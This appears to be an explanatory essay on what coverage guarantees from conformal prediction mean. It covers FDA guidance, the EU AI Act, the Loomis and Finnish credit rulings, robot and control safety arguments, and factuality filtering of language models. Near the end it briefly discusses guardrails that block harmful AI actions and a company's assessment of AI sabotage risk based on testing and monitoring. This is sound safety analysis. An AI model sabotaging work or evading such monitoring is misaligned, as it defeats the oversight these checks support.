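A patient who hears that 49 of 700 people with her result had cancer has to trust the clinic's figure. A regulator can ask to see the records, and a court can decide whether a figure about other people may count against someone. Regulators and courts have said little about coverage so far. Their existing rules and rulings are about accuracy, risk scores and credit scores, but they deal with the same problem of using a figure that describes a group in a decision that affects one person.

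### What the FDA asks of medical software

In the United States, software like the clinic's would probably count as a medical device, and its maker would apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025) sets out what such an application should contain. The FDA still listed it as a draft in July 2026, and even a final version would contain only recommendations.

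The FDA recognizes that a device's good results in some groups can hide poor results in others when a company tests only the whole population. It therefore asks companies to plan subgroup analyses before the study starts, generally by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease, clinical site and equipment, such as the brand of camera. A company that claims its device works well in patients over 70 needs enough of them for a proper statistical test, but otherwise a "reasonable" number is enough.

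That leaves small groups poorly protected, as an example from the FDA shows. It describes a fictional program that screens heart tracings for "Disease X" and was tested on 25,000 patients, a fifth of whom have the disease. The maker's target was for the 95 percent interval around the share of cases detected to stay above 75 percent. The program detects 84 percent of cases overall and meets that target. Among American Indian and Alaska Native patients, who make up only 1.3 percent of the sample, it detects 81.6 percent. If a fifth of them have the disease, that figure comes from about 65 people and its interval runs from about 70 to 89 percent, so the result for this group would miss the target. The FDA wants intervals around all estimates, so a reader could at least see the problem.

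For a study's main results, the FDA doesn't generally accept an estimate alone. It suggests comparing one end of the confidence interval with a goal fixed in advance. In the clinic's audit, 900 of 1,000 sets were correct, but by that standard this wouldn't support a claim of 90 percent coverage because the interval starts at 88 percent. The clinic would have needed about 920 correct sets.

The FDA also wants to know how uncertain a device's outputs are, and it suggests studies that test whether the device gives the same result when someone repeats the measurement. These studies don't test whether the result is correct, so a program that called the same unpigmented cancer benign every time would do very well.

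The FDA's advice on validation, labeling and public summaries doesn't mention coverage, prediction sets or validity for an individual. The closest item is a request for companies to describe, where applicable, the "statistical confidence level of predictions" in the public summary. A company could answer "90 percent", and the summary would then present a group figure as if it applied to each patient's prediction, which is the misreading the clinic is trying to avoid.

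Elsewhere the draft calls for a better figure than coverage. Its Disease X example states that 55 percent of patients with a positive result have the disease. Among 1,000 patients, the program correctly flags about 168 and wrongly flags about 136. The clinic's audit, broken down by the set issued, produces the same kind of figure, which gives a patient more information than the overall 90 percent does.

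The FDA also warns about programs that decline to answer. In its example, two phone apps for skin disease use the same model, but one rejects more photographs as low quality. That app will look more accurate if the rejected photographs were the hard cases. The FDA recommends reporting the share of rejected cases and recalculating the results as if the model had failed on all of them. A set with both labels raises the same problem. The clinic's single labels were right for 750 of 850 patients, or 88 percent, but the rate drops to 75 percent if the 150 patients with both labels count as failures.

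The FDA cautions that telling users about a serious risk to one group may not be enough to control that risk. A reviewer might therefore not be satisfied with a line in the manual about unpigmented lesions if the program still classifies them as benign.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act (2024) is binding law. Article 15 requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk to have an appropriate level of accuracy, and the provider must declare that level and its metrics in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must state what accuracy the deployer, such as a hospital or a bank, can expect and what could change it. They must also include, where applicable, information to help the deployer interpret the output and, "when appropriate", the system's performance for "specific persons or groups of persons" on whom the deployer will use it.

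These duties don't apply yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*National Law Review*, July 2026), an amending law has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, including credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The later date probably applies to the clinic's software.

Neither article mentions coverage or says which metric a provider must use. A provider could arguably declare "90 percent marginal coverage" and comply with Article 15 even if its system cannot tell a melanoma from a mole. The sensible reading of "specific persons" is kinds of people, such as patients with very dark skin, and not each individual. No provider could guarantee validity for each individual with a system that reads photographs, unless it made assumptions about the population or issued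 nearly useless prediction sets.

*A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, by Kladny and colleagues, mentions FUTURE-AI, a consensus guideline for AI in healthcare that calls for calibrated uncertainty estimates. The guideline isn't law, and the term "calibrated uncertainty" doesn't specify which cases the calibration averages over.

### The risk score in Loomis

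Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors said he had also been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. The report prepared for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that compares a defendant's criminal record and interview answers with data on other offenders. It rates the risk of reoffending on three scales from one to ten, and Loomis scored high on all three. The judge ruled out probation, partly because the assessment tools suggested he was at "extremely high risk to re-offend". The judge imposed sentences totaling eleven years, six of them in confinement.

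In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Loomis's argument that his COMPAS score violated his right to due process. He objected that the company kept its formula secret, so he couldn't test the score's accuracy. The court replied that he could check the 21 answers listed in the report and argue against the scores. He also objected that COMPAS takes sex into account, which the court accepted because it makes the scores more accurate. His lawyers had cited a 1976 case in which the US Supreme Court struck down different drinking ages for men and women despite some statistical support for the difference. But that case was about equal protection, which Loomis hadn't raised, so the Wisconsin court didn't settle that question.

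His remaining objection was that the judge had sentenced him on group data instead of as an individual. The court agreed that this would be a problem if the score had decided the sentence. But it reasoned that a score used as one factor among several gives a judge more information and so helps the judge individualize the sentence. The court also noted that the score had received little or no weight, since the judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without it.

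The court then barred judges from using such scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. A score also can't be the deciding factor in whether someone can live safely in the community under supervision. Judges must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Every report with a COMPAS score must carry written warnings, including that nobody had yet validated the program on a Wisconsin population and that the scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders but "not a particular high-risk individual".

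A score that can't identify a high-risk individual can still help a judge sentence an individual offender if the judge treats it as evidence to combine with other facts, as a doctor starts with the clinic's figure and then asks about bleeding. The court's own example supports this reading, since a young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest can score medium or high for violence without ever having committed a violent offense. The state's corrections department expects its staff to disagree with the program in about 10 percent of cases and wants them to override it when they do.

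The warnings help a judge much less in deciding how far to rely on the score. They contain no rates, so a judge learns that the score describes a group but not how many people in that group reoffended, or over what period. "High risk" could mean that 30 percent of the group reoffended, or 80 percent. An expert for Loomis testified that the court didn't know which state's population the program had compared him with. In her concurrence in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, Justice Abrahamson wanted judges to put a meaningful process of reasoning about the tool on the record, which would be hard without those numbers. The law professor Christopher Slobogin, quoted in ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, pointed out that a high score will still make a minimum sentence much less likely, all else being equal.

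### Refusals of credit

Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal took a stricter view of group statistics in 2018. A man had applied for credit to buy building materials online, and the lender, Svea Ekonomi, refused him without assessing his own finances. It relied on a score based on his age, sex, native language and place of residence. The scoring favored women over men and Swedish speakers over Finnish speakers, and he would have received the credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. The tribunal found direct discrimination on several grounds and prohibited the practice, with a conditional fine of €100,000.

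The decision was based on discrimination, not on the use of statistics. If the lender had scored the applicant on income and payment history, it would still have been comparing him with earlier borrowers. The decision therefore limits which facts may define a person's group, but doesn't forbid judging that person by the group's record.

United States law adds a duty to give reasons. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the specific reasons or that he can ask for them. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, it isn't enough to say that he failed to reach a qualifying score. By the same logic, it wouldn't be enough to say "our system issued the set {default}", whatever the coverage level.

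Regulation B allows statistical scoring if the lender builds the system from data on past applicants, validates it and rechecks it periodically. To find the reasons for a denial, the official commentary suggests that the lender look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of people who only just passed. A reason such as "too short a time in your current job" therefore describes the applicant, but the lender selects it by comparing his score with those of other applicants.

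These laws also affect which groups a lender can calibrate on. Suppose the prediction sets cover women less often than men, and the lender gives women their own threshold. Two applicants with identical finances could then receive different sets because of their sex, which Regulation B forbids lenders to consider when they judge creditworthiness. Checking coverage separately for women and men is much easier to defend, since it changes nobody's set. But lenders are not allowed to ask applicants their sex, with some exceptions such as mortgages, so they may lack the data. The FDA, by contrast, expects medical companies to report results by sex and race.

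### Margins of error for one offender

A court that wanted more than a warning might ask how precise a risk score is for the defendant. Hart, Michie and Cooke tried to answer this in *Precision of Actuarial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2007), the source of the card game in the second section. They studied two tools, the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG) and Static-99, which sort offenders into categories and give each category a rate of reoffending. For a category of n people with an observed rate p, a standard 95 percent interval is

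( p + z²/2n ± z√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n ), with z = 1.96.

They calculated a margin of error for one person by keeping the category's rate and setting n to 1. The table shows the results of both versions of the formula for the rates in the tools' original samples, the clinic's audit and a coin.

| Category | People or tosses | Rate | Interval for the group | Interval with n = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
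| VRAG, fifth of nine categories | 116 | 35% | 27–44% | 3–91% |
| VRAG, eighth of nine categories | 29 | 76% | 58–88% | 12–99% |
| Static-99, highest category | 129 | 52% | 43–60% | 6–95% |
| Cancer among patients with {benign} | 700 | 7% | 5–9% | 0–82% |
| Heads on a fair coin | 1,000,000 | 50% | 49.9–50.1% | 5–95% |

Hart and colleagues concluded that the group intervals were wide and that the individual intervals made the estimates "virtually meaningless". They advised using such tools with great caution or not at all.

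The last row shows the problem with the individual intervals. After a million tosses, the coin's chance of landing heads is known almost exactly, but the formula still gives 5 to 95 percent for the next toss. Hanson and Howard made this objection in *Individual Confidence Intervals Do Not Inform Decision-Makers About the Accuracy of Risk Assessment Evaluations* (2010). When an outcome can only be yes or no, such an interval is wide however good the tool is, so it can't help a court tell a good tool from a bad one.

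Imrey and Dawid went further in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (2015). They found the arguments seriously mistaken and wanted them kept out of the debate, partly because such reasoning would seem to count against statistical risk prediction in general. Dawid's objection to the card game applies here too, since one person's observed rate can only be 0 or 100 percent, not 52.

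The critics are right about the individual margins, and a court shouldn't admit them. The complaint about the group margins is sound, though. The top VRAG category had only nine men, and although all of them reoffended, the interval runs from 70 to 100 percent. The eighth category's interval overlaps the seventh's, which is 44 to 66 percent, so a lawyer could fairly question how much worse the higher category is. Hart and colleagues were also right that a category's rate may fit some of its members badly, but their formula doesn't measure how badly, because it uses no information about how the members differ.

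Courts therefore need the group interval, worded to make clear whose rate it is. Dawid's *On Individual Risk* (2018) quotes typical output from another violence program, which puts the likelihood that a named person will be violent "between 20 and 32 percent", with a best estimate of 26. It would be clearer to say that 26 percent of people with his result were violent, and that the true rate for such people is probably between 20 and 32 percent. Setting n to 1 would widen the range to 2 to 89 percent, and the court could learn nothing from it about the program or the man.

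### Whether a decision about one person needs individual evidence

Many people share Loomis's view that a court should judge a person on evidence about him. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson defended a version of it in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986). Suppose a bus injures someone and the only evidence is that one company runs most of the buses in town. That seems too little to hold the company liable, even if the probability that its bus was involved is well above one half. Thomson argues that the company's market share has no suitable causal connection with this accident, while the testimony of a witness who saw the bus does. At the clinic, a photograph would count as individual evidence in this sense because the lesion caused what the photograph shows, but the 999 past records would not.

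The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that the contrast is much less sharp than it looks. A court believes the witness because of a generalization about other people, that those who see a bus in reasonable light usually get its color right. Likewise, a doctor can use the photograph only because she, or the model, has learned from other lesions what a cancer looks like.

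Schauer seems right about evidence. Nobody can estimate a probability from a photograph without data from other cases, so a rule that banned group data would ban diagnosis. But the demand for individual evidence is also about how institutions should treat people, and his argument doesn't answer that part. An institution should look at the relevant facts it can easily get about a person, and let him correct them and add others. The Finnish lender didn't do this. Loomis could correct his 21 answers, but he couldn't find out how much each one counted.

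It also matters whether someone can change the facts that count against him. A borrower can pay his bills on time, but he can't change his native language. The demand for more than a group figure is also stronger when a decision punishes or refuses someone than when it offers help. A 7 percent chance of cancer is enough to offer a biopsy, but hardly anyone would accept a 66 percent chance of guilt as enough for prison.

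Dawid argues that an individual's risk always depends on which information is used to calculate it. Regulators and courts can make that choice explicit by requiring institutions to list the facts they used and by prohibiting the use of some facts.

### What a reviewer should ask for

A reviewer can use these laws and rulings to draw up a short list of requests, although none of them addresses coverage directly. The reviewer might work for a regulator or a hospital's purchasing department, or might be checking a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

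1. The population. The company should say where and when it collected the calibration cases, with what equipment, whom it left out and how it established the true outcomes. For a lender, it should also say whether the data include anyone the lender would normally refuse.
2. The calibration size. This should be the number of separate people, not photographs, with the date of the last calibration. It should come with the coverage that the company can guarantee for the threshold now in use, which for the clinic's 999 cases is 88.4 percent with 95 percent confidence. If the company quotes 90 percent and has only ten cases, the reviewer should send the application back.
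3. Coverage by group, for groups that the company named in a dated plan before it saw the results. Each figure needs its count and interval. At the clinic, 156 of 200 sets for scalp lesions were right, which gives an interval of 72 to 83 percent. That is enough to conclude that the 90 percent doesn't hold for these patients. The company should also report how often each group receives a set with every label, since it could reach 90 percent in a group by telling its members almost nothing.
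4. Results by set issued, such as 651 of 700 for {benign} and 99 of 150 for {malignant}. If there are too many possible sets to list, the company can group them by whether they leave out a dangerous diagnosis. The reviewer should ask how common each outcome was in the test, because these rates change when the system moves from a referral clinic to a screening program.
5. The wording that doctors, patients or applicants will see, as it appears on the screen, with the results of a test of whether they understood it. The reviewer should reject any sentence that presents the coverage level as the probability for the case on the screen. "There is a 90 percent chance that this result is right" fails, even if every number in the first four answers is correct.

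## Using a coverage level in a safety argument

A reviewer who gets good answers to all five requests still has to decide whether the system is safe enough for its stated use. Safety arguments for robots and vehicles now commonly use coverage levels. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) lists perception, prediction, control, verification before use, and monitoring during use as areas where engineers rely on conformal prediction.

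Suppose a delivery robot has to cross streets. Before each crossing, it predicts a range for the time until the next vehicle arrives, and the range contains the true time at 99 percent of crossings. The robot crosses only if it would reach the other side before the earliest time in the range. The maker has to establish several things before concluding that each crossing is at least 99 percent safe.

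| Claim | What it needs |
|---|---|
| The ranges are right 99 percent of the time in test conditions | A guarantee for the calibration set in use, not an average over all possible ones |
| They are right as often on real streets | Streets and traffic like those in the calibration data |
| They are right as often when a crossing is dangerous | Coverage measured at dangerous crossings |
| They are right all day | A guarantee for whole days, not single crossings |
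| The robot is safe whenever the range is right | A correct model of its own speed and of the road, and a safe place to wait |
| The remaining misses are tolerable | Evidence about how much harm they do and what limits it |

The first claim is the easiest to support. *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (2026) uses a calibration-conditional guarantee because the car keeps the same calibration set while it drives. The method raises the required coverage by √(ln(1/β)/2N), where N is the number of calibration cases and β is the accepted chance of drawing a calibration set that gives too little coverage. For 99 percent coverage, this increase must be below 0.01, which requires about 15,000 cases at β = 0.05. Duchi notes that bounds that account for the error level are sharper when that level is small. By the exact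 calculation from the third section, 299 cases are enough if the threshold is their highest score.

### Rare hazards

Suppose a vehicle is speeding at 0.5 percent of crossings. Then 100,000 crossings would include 500 speeding vehicles, and 99 percent coverage allows 1,000 misses. The robot's ranges could be wrong for every speeding vehicle and still have 99.5 percent coverage overall. This could easily happen, because a model trained mostly on ordinary traffic will tend to predict that a speeding vehicle will arrive later than it does.

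Guaranteeing even 90 percent coverage for speeding vehicles would take 99.95 percent coverage overall, by the counting argument for small groups. The maker could instead calibrate on speeding vehicles alone. It would need 299 of them to have 95 percent confidence in 99 percent coverage, which means recording about 60,000 ordinary crossings. Staging the cases on a test track would be faster, but the maker would then have to show that staged speeding resembles real speeding. If the robot can't tell beforehand which vehicles will speed, it has to use the stricter threshold everywhere, so it will wait at many streets it could have crossed.

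Coverage also counts all misses equally. A vehicle that arrives later than the predicted range is a miss but does no harm. One that arrives half a second before the range may only have to brake, while one that arrives five seconds before it may hit the robot. The maker can leave out the harmless misses by predicting only an earliest arrival time, but it still needs separate evidence about how early the remaining misses are.

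### Repeated use

A robot that makes 100 crossings a day with 99 percent coverage has a 37 percent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of a day with no misses if the misses are independent. Without independence, the same coverage is compatible with anything from 99 percent of days having no misses, if all the misses fall on the one day in a hundred with fog, to none, if every day has exactly one miss.

The maker can get a guarantee for whole days by scoring each past day by its worst crossing and setting the threshold from those scores. At least 99 percent of days will then have no miss, on average over calibration sets, provided the days are exchangeable. This takes at least 99 recorded days, however many crossings each day contains. It takes at least 299 to have 95 percent confidence that the threshold actually used reaches the 99 percent level.

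An online service that answers a million queries at 99 percent coverage would produce about 10,000 misses on average. If the service calibrated on 999 cases, the actual number would probably lie between 4,800 and 17,000, depending mainly on which 999 cases it had. In *False Coverage Proportion Control for Conformal Prediction*, Blain, Thirion and Neuvial (2025) point out that the share of misses can fluctuate strongly around its average. They observe that if one splits a data set many times, the standard method may exceed its target share of misses in most of the splits. They propose a method that keeps the share below a limit with a chosen probability. Even then, all the misses could be on one kind of query, such as questions about drug doses for children.

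### Inputs that someone chooses

A user who wants the service to fail can try many queries and keep the ones that cause a miss. At 99 percent coverage, 100 independent queries have a 63 percent chance of producing at least one miss. The user can then send that query a thousand times or publish it for others to use. Coverage on those queries may be zero, even though the service has not changed. The rank argument fails because the user chose the new cases by looking at the results, so they are no longer exchangeable with the calibration cases.

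Inputs can depend on the system even when no one means harm. People may ask a tool the questions they couldn't answer themselves, which are harder than the test questions. Drivers who learn that delivery robots always wait may stop slowing down for them.

Some methods adjust the threshold as results come in, and Angelopoulos and colleagues cover prediction sets for adversarial sequences, in which an opponent may choose the cases, in their textbook. A simple method makes the sets larger after each miss and slightly smaller after each success, which keeps the long-run share of misses near the target whatever the opponent does. But it needs the true outcome soon after each prediction. It also controls only the average miss rate over time, so an opponent who accepts many failed attempts can still cause a miss when it matters most.

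### Certifying a control system

Engineers who certify a controller often want an upper limit on its failure rate. They traditionally run it many times under independent conditions, count the failures and calculate a confidence interval for that rate. If a robot completes 299 test days without a collision, its maker can state with 95 percent confidence that collisions occur on at most 1 percent of such days. If it has one collision in that time, the limit is 1.6 percent.

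Some researchers have used calibration-conditional conformal prediction for this instead. Coppola and Mazo (2025), in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, argue that this is a mistake, because the conformal guarantee concerns the prediction sets, not the failure rate. Their example has only two test runs, each of which ends safely or in a collision. At the error level they choose, the prediction set for the next run is {safe, collision} if both test runs ended in a collision, and {safe} otherwise. For any number E between 0 and 1, the guarantee is

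P( coverage given the two runs ≥ 1 − E ) ≥ E².

If the true collision rate is 60 percent and E is 0.5, the prediction set should have at least 50 percent coverage for at least 25 percent of all pairs of test runs. Both runs end in a collision in 36 percent of pairs, and the set is then {safe, collision}, which can't be wrong. In the other 64 percent of pairs the set is {safe}, which is right only 40 percent of the time. The guarantee holds only because of the sets that list both outcomes. An engineer who saw one safe run and one collision would get {safe}, and would be wrong to conclude that the collision rate is at most 50 percent.

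Coppola and Mazo conclude that the method can't provide a valid confidence interval for a failure rate. They name three papers from 2024 whose safety certifications they consider incorrect for this reason, and recommend ordinary binomial intervals.

They are right that the guarantee isn't itself a limit on the failure rate, but their conclusion seems too strong when the error level is fixed in advance. Suppose the engineer states "at most 50 percent" whenever the set is {safe}, and states no limit otherwise. If the true rate is 50 percent or less, she is never wrong. If it is higher, she is right when she states no limit, which she does whenever both runs end in a collision. That happens more than 25 percent of the time. Her statements are right at least 25 percent of the time whatever the true rate, which is what a 25 percent confidence interval requires. Her statement in the example was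 wrong, but any procedure with less than 100 percent confidence is sometimes wrong.

The interval is crude because it amounts to a pass mark set before the test. If the maker allows no collisions in 299 days and one occurs, the set is {safe, collision} and the maker learns nothing about the rate from it, whereas the ordinary interval still gives the limit of 1.6 percent.

Engineers also can't choose the conformal error level after counting the failures, because the proof treats it as fixed. Coppola and Mazo find this error in one of the 2024 papers, and *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) appears to repeat it by calculating the error level α from the number of unsafe calibration runs. Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, repair the argument by making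 the conformal guarantee hold for every possible number of failures at once. The resulting limit is looser than the ordinary one. Their oscillator simulations gave the following average limits on the failure rate, with a one-in-a-billion chance that a limit is too low.

| Test runs | Ordinary limit | Repaired conformal limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 2.26% | 2.80% |
| 15,000 | 0.73% | 0.84% |

Their equations also show that, without the repair, the conformal formula gives the same number as the ordinary limit. A certificate that uses the faulty proof may therefore still state a sound figure, if the runs were independent and the maker fixed the controller and the definition of failure before the runs. A certifier can check the figure by recalculating it from the raw count.

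Conformal prediction adjusts the set, while the ordinary method measures how often an existing set fails. Dietrich and colleagues started with a region that contained the oscillator's later states more than 95 percent of the time. Conformal prediction with a 95 percent target made the region smaller. That saves space, but in a safety argument it removes a margin the system already had. A sensible approach is to use conformal prediction to set a margin when there isn't a good one, then run the finished controller on fresh cases and count the failures.

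### A failure rate and its pattern of use

Even a valid limit of 1 percent applies only to days like the test days. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made the same point about software in 1993. They explained that a program fails only when it receives an input that triggers one of its faults, so its failure rate depends on how often such inputs occur. Engineers call the expected mix of inputs the operational profile. Two customers who run the same program with different profiles can have very different failure rates.

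Coverage also depends on the mix of cases, as it did with the clinic's unpigmented lesions. If the robot's ranges are right at 99.5 percent of daytime crossings and 90 percent of night-time ones, raising the share of night crossings from 5 to 30 percent more than triples the miss rate. *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds Under Covariate Shift* (Pournaderi and Xiang, 2026) derives limits on coverage after such a change, based on the severity of the change and the size of the training data. A safety argument that uses such a limit needs evidence that the change will stay within a stated size.

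Testing also cannot establish very low failure rates. A common target for critical aircraft functions is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Establishing that with 95 percent confidence from tests alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years on one machine. Ricky Butler and George Finelli reached the same conclusion in a 1993 paper on life-critical software. Littlewood and Strigini added that a program that has run for some time without failing has only about a one-half chance of running as long again without failing, if nothing else is known about it. Coverage has the same limitation, since a level of 99.9999 percent needs at least 999,999 calibration cases before the threshold can exclude anything.

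Butler and Finelli also considered backup programs written by separate teams. If two programs each fail once in 10,000 hours and they fail independently, they should fail together far less often. But separate teams can make the same mistakes, and showing that joint failures are rare enough would take as much testing as before.

### Factuality guarantees for language models

These problems are easy to see in language models, because people use one model for very different questions. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) adapted conformal prediction to remove false statements from a model's answers. Their method can use a simple confidence score for each claim.

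1. Split each calibration answer into separate claims, and score how confident the model is in each one.
2. For each answer, find the lowest cut-off at which all the remaining claims are true.
3. Rank these cut-offs and take the one at the usual conformal rank as the threshold.
4. In the answer to a new question, delete every claim that scores below the threshold.

At a 90 percent level, at least 90 percent of the answers shortened by deleting claims should contain no false claim. This guarantee holds on average over questions exchangeable with the calibration questions, and an answer counts as correct even if every claim has been deleted. On one set of questions, the method raised the share of wholly correct answers by GPT-4, a 2023 model, from 30 to 80 percent while keeping most of the claims.

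In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) warn that such methods may do systematically worse on the questions where safety matters most. They also find that the filter removes too many claims. When they asked an older GPT model how often people need a shingles vaccine, filtering at a 90 percent level removed almost the whole answer. They therefore let the level vary between questions so that about 70 percent of claims are kept, which lowered the level for the vaccine answer to 63 percent. Among answers with a stated level of 70 to 80 percent, between 70 and 80 percent should be free of false claims, and the method can guarantee this within named groups of questions.

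An accurate coverage level of 63 percent is more useful than a misleading 90 percent, but it doesn't show that medical advice is safe to follow. There could still be a 37 percent chance that the advice contains at least one false claim, and the method allows this risk in order to keep more of the text. Anyone making a safety argument would have to start from the harm a false claim could do and then decide how much text to show.

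In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) later measured how coverage varies by topic. They tested fairly small models on eight topics, with 300 answers for each, and aimed for 80 percent of the filtered answers to contain no false claim. The table shows the share that contained none, for five of the topics and two of the models.

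| Topic | Mistral 7B, one threshold | Gemma-3 12B, one threshold | Gemma-3 12B, adapted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artworks | 75.5% | 65.1% | 81.2% |
| Events | 78.0% | 74.0% | 77.7% |
| Biographies | 81.4% | 75.4% | 79.8% |
| Landmarks | 73.3% | 79.8% | 79.3% |
| Movies | 83.6% | 87.7% | 80.0% |

With one threshold for all topics, more than a third of Gemma's filtered answers about artworks still contained a false claim, compared with about an eighth of its answers about movies. Mistral did worst on landmarks, where Gemma roughly met the target. A developer who switches models therefore needs to measure coverage by topic again, because the weak topics may change.

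The adapted threshold comes from a small network that uses a question's wording to predict how strict the filter should be. It reduced Gemma's average distance from the target from 6.5 to 0.9 percentage points without using topic labels. But the formal guarantee still holds only on average over all questions, and the results don't rule out low coverage for a narrower subject, such as little-known painters.

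Even with one threshold, the filter removed between 79 and 90 percent of the claims, depending on the topic and model, leaving about four or five per answer. The researchers used another model, GPT-4o, to decide which claims were true. Its labels mostly matched human labels on a sample of 40 claims, but the guarantee is based on GPT-4o's labels, so any claim it wrongly accepts counts as true.

Deleting claims causes another problem when they depend on each other. If the filter removes the second step of a calculation, the third is left unsupported, even if it is true. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) requires the remaining steps to be correct and to support one another. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) objects that this assumes the dependencies between steps are known, and in practice they may not be. Instead of deleting claims, *Conformal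 Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) steers the model toward answers made of claims it is confident in. It reports that these answers are more useful than filtered ones at the same level of factuality, especially when claims depend on each other.

None of this gives a guarantee for one question, for the reasons in the third section. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) aims instead for coverage that holds across chosen features of the prompt.

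### Bounds for the particular context

Some researchers make strong assumptions so that they can bound the risk of a single action. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a guardrail that estimates, before an AI system acts, how likely the action is to cause harm in that context. The guardrail searches many hypotheses about how the world works for one that is plausible given the data and under which the action is likely to cause harm. It blocks the action if the probability of harm under that hypothesis is too high.

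The idea relies on a property of Bayes' rule. Suppose the true hypothesis, the one that generates the data, starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000. Then there is at most a 1 percent chance that its probability will ever fall below 1 in 100,000, even if the data are not independent. A guardrail that checks every hypothesis with a probability of at least 1 in 100,000 therefore has at least a 99 percent chance of always including the true one. As long as it does, the highest risk it finds for any action in any context is at least the true risk.

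For the delivery robot, this would give a limit for the street in front of it instead of an average over streets. But it works only if the true hypothesis is on the list with a probability above zero, someone can calculate the probabilities, and "harm" is defined exactly. The guardrail may also block too much, because among thousands of barely plausible hypotheses, one will often predict a disaster. It would then be as uninformative as a prediction set that lists every label.

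*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, describes a broader family of such proposals. Each has a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces either a checkable proof that the system meets the specification within that model or a limit on the probability that it fails to. If the robot's model assumes that no vehicle exceeds 60 km/h, the verifier can prove that a crossing is safe even though a driver at 90 km/h could hit the robot. The maker therefore has to ask whether the model is true of this crossing, just as a maker relying on coverage has to ask whether this crossing is like the average one.

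A safety argument for a general-purpose AI model can also be made without either kind of figure. In its 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk, Anthropic judged the risk to be very low but not negligible. It based that judgment on tests of a model's behavior and abilities and on the company's monitoring, not on a coverage level.

### Coverage as one piece of evidence

Coverage can serve as evidence in a safety argument about one step for a defined population. At the skin clinic, the harm to prevent is a cancer not being treated in time, so the argument should start from the 49 of 200 cancers that were given the prediction set {benign} in the audit, not from the overall 90 percent coverage.

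The clinic's fallback is the doctor, who examines every patient. Suppose that on her own she would miss 20 of the 200 cancers. If her mistakes are independent of the model's, about five cancers get past both. If she misses only lesions that the model also misses, all 20 get past both. The clinic can't assume independence, because the doctor and the model see the same lesion. Butler and Finelli couldn't assume it for separately written programs either. The clinic has to count how many cancers both missed, using diagnoses that the doctor wrote down before she saw the sets.

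The clinic then has to argue separately about severity. A missed cancer found at a follow-up visit three months later does less harm than one not found for two years, so the clinic needs evidence about how many patients come back and how fast the tumors grow.

The clinic also needs to monitor coverage, because all these figures depend on the current camera and mix of patients. Suppose a new camera lowers overall coverage from 90 to 85 percent. If the clinic raises an alarm at 28 or more wrong sets among 200 patients, it has a less than 5 percent chance of a false alarm, but only about a 70 percent chance of noticing the drop. It would also have to wait for the diagnoses, which take longest for the patients it reassured and sent home. It is safer to stop relying on {benign} as soon as the camera changes and resume only after a new calibration and audit.
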